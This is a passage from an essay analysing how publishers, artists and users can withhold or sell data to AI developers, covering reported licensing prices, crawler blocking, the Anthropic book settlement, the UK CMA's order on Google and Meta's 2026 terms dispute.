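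The model is based on the assumption that people are purely self-interested, but many protesters aren't. An artist may refuse on principle, without calculating the benefit. Personal disadvantages still matter, though. Vincent and Hecht (2020) point out that a strike against a recommendation system may be hard to sustain because the strikers' own recommendations get worse, a drawback that people who opt out of training on chats don't face.

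People who only want privacy have the opposite incentives. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) models users who can have their data removed from a trained system, and it treats an accurate model as the shared benefit. The free riders are then the people who withdraw their data and hope that enough others leave theirs in. Someone who only wants privacy needs no persuading to opt out, but has no reason to want the strike to damage the model.

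### Giving data to a competitor

As well as withholding data, people can give it to a competitor whose conduct they prefer. Vincent and Hecht (2021) call this "conscious data contribution". They simulated a large company and a small one, and measured how well each one's technology performed as it lost or gained data. In some cases, contributions from 20% of users brought the small company 80% of the way to the large company's best performance.

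This works because extra data helps less and less as a dataset grows. Losing a fifth of its data barely hurts the large company, but gaining the same amount can greatly help a company that had very little. The scaling law gives a similar result for language models. Suppose the large developer has 10 trillion tokens, the small one has 100 billion, and both train models of the same size.

| Effect of 2 trillion tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues' constants | Besiroglu and colleagues' constants |
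|---|---|---|
| Rise in the large developer's loss if people withdraw them | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Fall in the small developer's loss if people contribute them | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| Share of the original gap that the contribution closes | 79% | 82% |

The contribution helps the small developer at least 30 times as much as the withdrawal hurts the large one. People can also do both, by deleting their data from the large developer and giving it to the small one.

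Free-riding remains a problem, because everyone can benefit from a better competitor without contributing data to it. Contributing data also helps only if the competitor doesn't already have it. A small developer can already get public web pages from Common Crawl, so another copy of someone's blog adds nothing, but private chats or specialists' corrections might help. Even with more data, a small developer still needs the computing power to train on it.

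The simplest way to contribute data to a competitor is to use its product. Where data portability laws let people download their existing data from a company, they can also give that data to the competitor, though Vincent and colleagues caution that it may not be in a form another company can use.

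## Turning refusal into bargaining power

Data strikers need a developer to respond, and so do publishers that want a licence fee. Refusing gives them a real lever only if two conditions hold:

```
price < min(loss, substitute, taking)
cost < chance × gain
```

- `price` is what the developer would have to pay, or what a change of policy would cost it.
- `loss` is what the developer would lose by leaving the data out.
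- `substitute` is the cost of replacing the data with similar material.
- `taking` is the cost of using the data anyway, for instance from a copy on another site, including any damages a court might award.
- `cost` is what the refuser gives up by refusing, such as readers.
- `gain` is what a deal would be worth to the refuser, and `chance` is how much refusing raises the probability of getting one.

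A developer won't pay more for data than its cheapest alternative would cost. Suppose that leaving out a newspaper's articles would cost a developer $10 million, buying a rival's would cost $3 million, and using copies from a public archive would carry expected legal costs of $100,000. The newspaper can't expect more than $100,000, however good its journalism is. If it keeps its future articles out of the archive, the limit for those articles rises to $3 million.

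### Large publishers, small sites, artists and chatbot users

A large publisher is best placed to meet both conditions. It produces articles every day that nobody has copied yet, and it can afford engineers to block crawlers and lawyers to sue. The main drawback of blocking is lost readers. Suppose the publisher earns $10 million a year from website visits, blocking would reduce that by 10%, and a licence would bring in $5 million. Over one year, blocking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a deal by more than 20 percentage points.

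The regional newspaper may have the only record of how high the river rose, but a developer won't pay for that record without knowing it exists. Negotiating a contract could also cost more than the data is worth. A small site therefore needs an organisation that bargains for many sites at once, or a system that charges crawlers automatically.

An artist loses almost nothing by switching on an opt-out, but may lose commissions by taking a portfolio offline. Either way, the developer loses a few hundred pictures out of billions. Most of an artist's bargaining power comes from copyright, which can make it expensive for a developer to use the pictures despite the refusal. Few artists can afford a lawsuit alone, so they depend on class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many.

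Chatbot users can usually opt out of having their chats used for training for free, but one person's chats are worth very little to the developer. Cancelling a $20 monthly subscription costs the company $240 a year in revenue, so for most paying customers, cancelling puts more pressure on the company than opting out. The exceptions are specialists whose judgements a developer can't easily get elsewhere.

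### What developers pay

Developers still pay nothing for most of the web content they use, as Zhu points out. When they do pay, they rarely publish the price, so most known figures come from press reports.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products |
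| New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| HarperCollins, for some nonfiction books | Microsoft | $5,000 per book for three years |

In February 2024, Reuters reported the Reddit figure as the value of a deal with Google. Zhu attributes the same sum to OpenAI, which signed its own deal with Reddit three months later without announcing a price.

These sums are large, but they don't change the sellers' finances much. Amazon's payment is about 1% of the New York Times's annual revenue. The prices also cover different things. A news licence may let a chatbot quote today's articles, while the HarperCollins licence covers training on finished books.

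### Blocks, lawsuits and fresh news

Some publishers say that blocking crawlers led developers to negotiate. Neil Vogel, chief executive of the American magazine publisher People Inc., said in September 2025 that large AI companies had approached his company after it began using Cloudflare to block their crawlers. Two months later, People Inc. announced a deal with Microsoft. Publishers such as Le Monde, which admits OpenAI's crawlers under licence and refuses those of other companies, at least avoid giving away content that they sell.

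But a publisher's account of its own negotiations is weak evidence, because the publisher has an interest in persuading other developers that its block works. Vogel also can't know whether Microsoft would have made an offer anyway. The order of events in other cases is mixed evidence on whether blocking leads to offers.

| Seller and buyer | Date of deal | What the seller had done before |
|---|---|---|
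| Associated Press and OpenAI | July 2023 | OpenAI had not yet published GPTBot's name, so there was no named training crawler to block |
| Reddit and Google | Early 2024 | Ended free bulk access to its data in 2023; blocked most crawlers only after the deal |
| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | Blocked GPTBot in August 2023 and sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December |
| People Inc. and Microsoft | November 2025 | Blocked AI crawlers through Cloudflare |

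The Associated Press got a deal without blocking crawlers, and Reddit may have blocked them mainly to protect a price it had already obtained. The New York Times had blocked crawlers and sued AI developers, but its first big licence came from Amazon, which it hadn't sued. Amazon may have wanted to avoid a lawsuit, or it may simply have wanted the articles and recipes for its voice assistant.

AI developers sometimes pay for data even when the supplier has no power to refuse them. Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text for free under its licence, yet Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pay the Wikimedia Foundation for a fast and reliable supply. Fresh news has a similar value because developers can't get it from old archives. The training opt-out that four companies backed in October 2026 is a concession, but it doesn't cover real-time retrieval, which Abu-Fadel describes as an important part of some licensing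 agreements.

Blocking, suing and publishing fresh news probably work best together, because a block makes articles harder for AI developers to take, a lawsuit makes taking them riskier, and fresh reporting is harder to replace. Nobody seems to have measured their separate effects. A good test would follow publishers of similar size and subject, some of which began blocking for unrelated reasons, such as a change of hosting company, and compare how many deals each group signed.

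The largest known payment to rights-holders came from a lawsuit and involved no blocking. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by book authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The company had downloaded the books from pirate libraries, which authors could not have prevented by changing the settings on their own websites. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic could in theory have had to pay more than $70 billion.

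The settlement compensated authors for how Anthropic had obtained their books, not for training on them. The judge, William Alsup, had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, and that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books and scan them. Under this ruling, a developer can use a book for the cost of buying and scanning one copy. The case won authors a large payment but gave them little power to charge for future training.

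### Charging crawlers by the page

In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system called Pay Per Crawl, which could spare small sites the cost of negotiating. A site's owner sets a price for each page. When an AI crawler requests a page without agreeing to pay, Cloudflare withholds the page and returns the price with the code 402, which means "Payment Required". The crawler can then repeat the request and accept the price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner.

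The payments are likely to be small. At a tenth of a cent per page, a site with 50,000 pages would earn $50 from each developer that collected all of them once. Charging per fetch also leaves much of an AI system's use of a page unpaid, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answer some users' questions from a stored copy.

Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025 with the support of Reddit, Yahoo and others, lets site owners ask for payment each time a page contributes to an AI answer. Owners can't count those answers themselves, so they have to rely on the developer to report them. The standard's founders also set up a collective to negotiate for its members.

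Neither system can force a developer to pay. The owner earns nothing if the developer finds the same text for free elsewhere or disguises its crawler as an ordinary browser.

### What blocking costs a publisher

Zhao and Berman's *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) is the best-known study of these losses. It used difference-in-differences, the same method as the Unsplash study, to compare news publishers that blocked AI crawlers with those that didn't. Blocking reduced total traffic to large publishers by 23% and visits by real people by 14%.

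The lower figure matters more to a publisher that sells advertising or subscriptions, because total traffic includes bots. At 14%, the large publisher in the earlier example would lose $1.4 million a year, and to be worthwhile, blocking would have to raise its chance of a deal by more than 28 percentage points.

Blocking may not have caused the whole loss. Chatbots sent news sites few readers in those years, so losing chatbot links can hardly explain a 14% fall by itself. Publishers also chose when to block, and some may have blocked because they expected to lose readers to AI anyway. The result for large publishers may not apply to small sites. A publisher that blocks only training crawlers may also lose less than one that blocks AI search as well.

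### Google's search crawler

Refusing Google is riskier than refusing other AI developers. Googlebot collects pages for Google's search index, and Google also uses that index to write AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. A site that blocks Googlebot disappears from both the search results and the summaries. Until 2026, a publisher couldn't keep its articles out of AI Overviews without also damaging its ordinary search listings.

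The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has ordered Google to separate the two choices. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal designation that lets it set rules for the company's conduct. It imposed the first of these rules, the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), on 3 June. Google must let publishers keep content collected for search from being used to train its generative AI or to generate AI answers, both in search and in other products such as Gemini.

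Google must not rank publishers lower in ordinary results for refusing. According to the summary in the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, with three more months to let publishers opt out single pages. It must also tell publishers how often its AI features show their content and how often users click on it, so they can better judge what they would lose by refusing. But Google may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

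The rule covers only what UK users see, but *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide. Controls that applied only in the UK would be much less useful to a publisher like the Guardian, which earns 38% of its revenue abroad.

The CMA said the order would put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google". Single-page controls should help, because a publisher can withhold its most valuable reporting and leave the rest in AI Overviews. But some respondents to the CMA's consultation thought AI Overviews had become too prominent for publishers to risk leaving. A newspaper that opts out also leaves more room for rivals that stay. The same respondents wanted the CMA to move faster on fair terms, including payment. The CMA has promised further measures "if needed".

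The order reduces the harm publishers suffer from refusing, but it does little to make their refusals hurt Google. The CMA doesn't expect withdrawals from training to reduce the quality of Google's AI significantly, partly because Google already has a huge index and can pay for content it needs. Researchers have also measured only small losses in models trained without opted-out data. The small expected effect made the order easier to justify, but it also suggests that publishers can't charge much for the use of their content in training. They probably have more bargaining power over AI answers about current events, because an old index is less useful for those.

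Google objected to letting publishers opt out of training while staying in the answers that Gemini and its other products generate. It called this free-riding, because publishers would keep the traffic without contributing to the models behind those products. Other respondents argued that publishers had agreed to crawling only so that search results could display and link to their pages. The CMA did not require separate controls for products outside search, saying it had seen no evidence that it needed them to meet its aims. Zhu, by contrast, recommends separate controls so that publishers can set different prices for training and search.

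Opted-out articles can still end up in Google's models. Google doesn't have to remove articles that it added to a model before the publisher opted out. It isn't allowed to get around an opt-out by paying another company to crawl the site, but it can use open datasets that contain the same articles. Many publishers objected to this exception, and the CMA replied that such datasets are available to everyone.

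Some publishers had asked for a stronger remedy, a separate Google crawler for AI. They could have blocked it on their own servers and checked their logs to see whether Google obeyed. Google called the proposal an extreme measure that would disrupt search. The CMA rejected it as too expensive, partly because a second crawler would place extra load on every website. Googlebot already accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, according to figures the CMA cites. Without a separate crawler, publishers can't verify what Google does with a page after Googlebot fetches it, and depend on the CMA to check.

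### The dispute over Meta's terms

In October 2026 publishers and Meta clashed over new terms for business accounts. The original terms let Meta use content from a business's own website to "develop, improve, research, train" its products (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*). A newspaper with a Facebook page would have had to accept this without payment or give up its business account. Meta said it wanted accurate information about products for sale and was not trying to scrape news sites.

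Courts in two countries stopped Meta from applying the terms to the media companies that had sued. In Norway, 180 media companies sued together. The Oslo District Court ruled for them within days, on 28 October, according to Mediebedriftene's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), a notice from their trade association. The court suspended the terms until it could fully assess whether they were legal. ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026) quotes the association's chair as saying the court had agreed that Meta holds a dominant position and that the terms were unreasonable.

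In Brazil, a São Paulo court went further on 3 November and ordered Meta to stop collecting AI training material from the members of three national media associations. The Straits Times' *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* (2026) reports that the judge, Guilherme Madeira Dezem, ruled without waiting for Meta's response because Meta's terms were due to take effect soon. He agreed that the harm would be irreversible once Meta had trained its AI on the articles, and he called demanding free content as a condition of staying on Meta's platforms "a manifest abuse of rights".

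The order also forbids Meta to restrict the accounts of outlets that reject the terms. Garcia (2026), in *Brazilian court bars Meta AI from using news content without publishers’ permission*, reports that the fine for disobeying is 1 million reais (about $183,000) a day, up to a total of 100 million reais. The Norwegian ruling came six days earlier, although the associations called their victory the first of its kind in any country.

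Both orders are temporary, and neither settles whether a developer may train on news it finds on the open web. They concern a company that used its control of social media to obtain consent.

The timeline in Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, helps to show whether public refusal played a part.

| Pressure on Meta | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| 15 October: the journalism site Nieman Lab reveals the terms | 16 October: removes the word "train" and limits the use to "advertising and business products" |
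| By 22 October: publishers and politicians in several countries object | 23 October: postpones the terms from 30 October to 20 November |
| 28 October: the Norwegian court suspends the terms | 28 October: promises to consult publishers first |
| 30 October: the CMA opens an investigation; 3 November: the Brazilian court rules | By 5 November: pauses the terms indefinitely |

Meta changed the wording and postponed the terms before any court had ruled, so public objection very likely helped. The indefinite pause can't be credited to public objection alone, since it followed an injunction and the start of a UK investigation. Two US senators, one from each party, had also asked Meta to withdraw the terms.

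The publishers' success did not depend on withholding data. They wanted to stay on Facebook without handing over their websites, and the rulings were based on Meta's power over them. The case is therefore much weaker evidence about whether a data strike would work than about whether companies can succeed by organising and going to court together. It is good evidence for the latter, which the Norwegian companies managed despite the usual temptation to free-ride.

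Meta has also conceded less than the headlines suggested. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that the older advertising terms remain in force and already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training. The pause also doesn't guarantee what the Norwegian association wanted, which was for Meta to respect publishers' opt-outs, use journalism in AI products only under voluntary, paid agreements, and not marginalise publishers that refused.

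Ordinary users gained nothing. ABC News notes that Meta could already train on their public posts. Norwegians can object to this, but their data protection authority says it is almost impossible to be sure an objection has worked, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026).

### Archives, researchers and small developers

Measures against AI companies also affect people who collect web pages for other reasons. Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, makes this objection in a June 2026 article that Techdirt republished. Journalists and researchers use crawlers to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, and the Internet Archive uses them to preserve old versions of websites. Other crawlers support price comparison and tools for people with disabilities.

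Noble is particularly worried about a proposed internet standard that would let crawlers prove their identity cryptographically. Sites could use it to recognise impostors, but also to admit only approved crawlers and charge them for access. Google or OpenAI could afford to pay, but an archive or a startup might not. She also opposes the IETF's work on AI preference signals because she fears the signals could become legally binding in some countries and give website owners a veto over lawful uses.

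She accepts that AI crawlers can overload websites and that publishers have reason to worry about their income. Publishers reply, as the Guardian's owner told the CMA, that making an article public doesn't give everyone permission to use it for any purpose. They also fear that AI companies could use archives to get around a block. Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of business affairs and licensing, told Nieman Lab in January 2026 that the Internet Archive's data interface would have been an obvious place for these companies to collect articles.

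The UK order's exception for open datasets makes this fear reasonable. If Google may train on an opted-out article it finds in an open dataset, the publisher has a reason to keep that article out of every archive that someone might use to build such a dataset. Rules on what developers may do with an article, wherever they found it, would harm archives less than blocks on who may fetch it. Publishers could then let the Internet Archive fetch their articles without also supplying Google with training data. But such rules need a regulator or court that can inspect training data, whereas a publisher can set up a block today.

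Amazon can afford a licence that costs $20 million a year, but a university or a new company cannot. If refusal makes payment normal, it could strengthen the companies that publishers most want to restrain. Publishers could reduce this effect by offering lower prices to small developers or free licences for research, without giving up their income from large companies.

### Who receives the money

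AI developers pay whoever controls access to the work or holds the rights to it, which may not be the person who created it. Reddit keeps its licence fees, although its users wrote the posts. Google's $60 million a year would have come to about 82 cents each if divided equally among the roughly 73 million people who used the site each day in late 2023. Even if Reddit shared its fees generously, most users would not receive a meaningful income. A platform's users might gain more by bargaining for a say in which companies may buy their posts.

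Authors and journalists do better when they have a contract or a union. HarperCollins offered authors half of the $5,000 fee for each book and let them decline. Le Monde has agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its income from AI deals. Many other publishers have announced licences without saying what their staff or freelance contributors will receive.

For most trade books, the Anthropic settlement split the payment equally between author and publisher by default, after legal fees. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but many were duplicates, and the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office. Many foreign and self-published authors had never registered, so they received nothing, even if Anthropic had downloaded their books.
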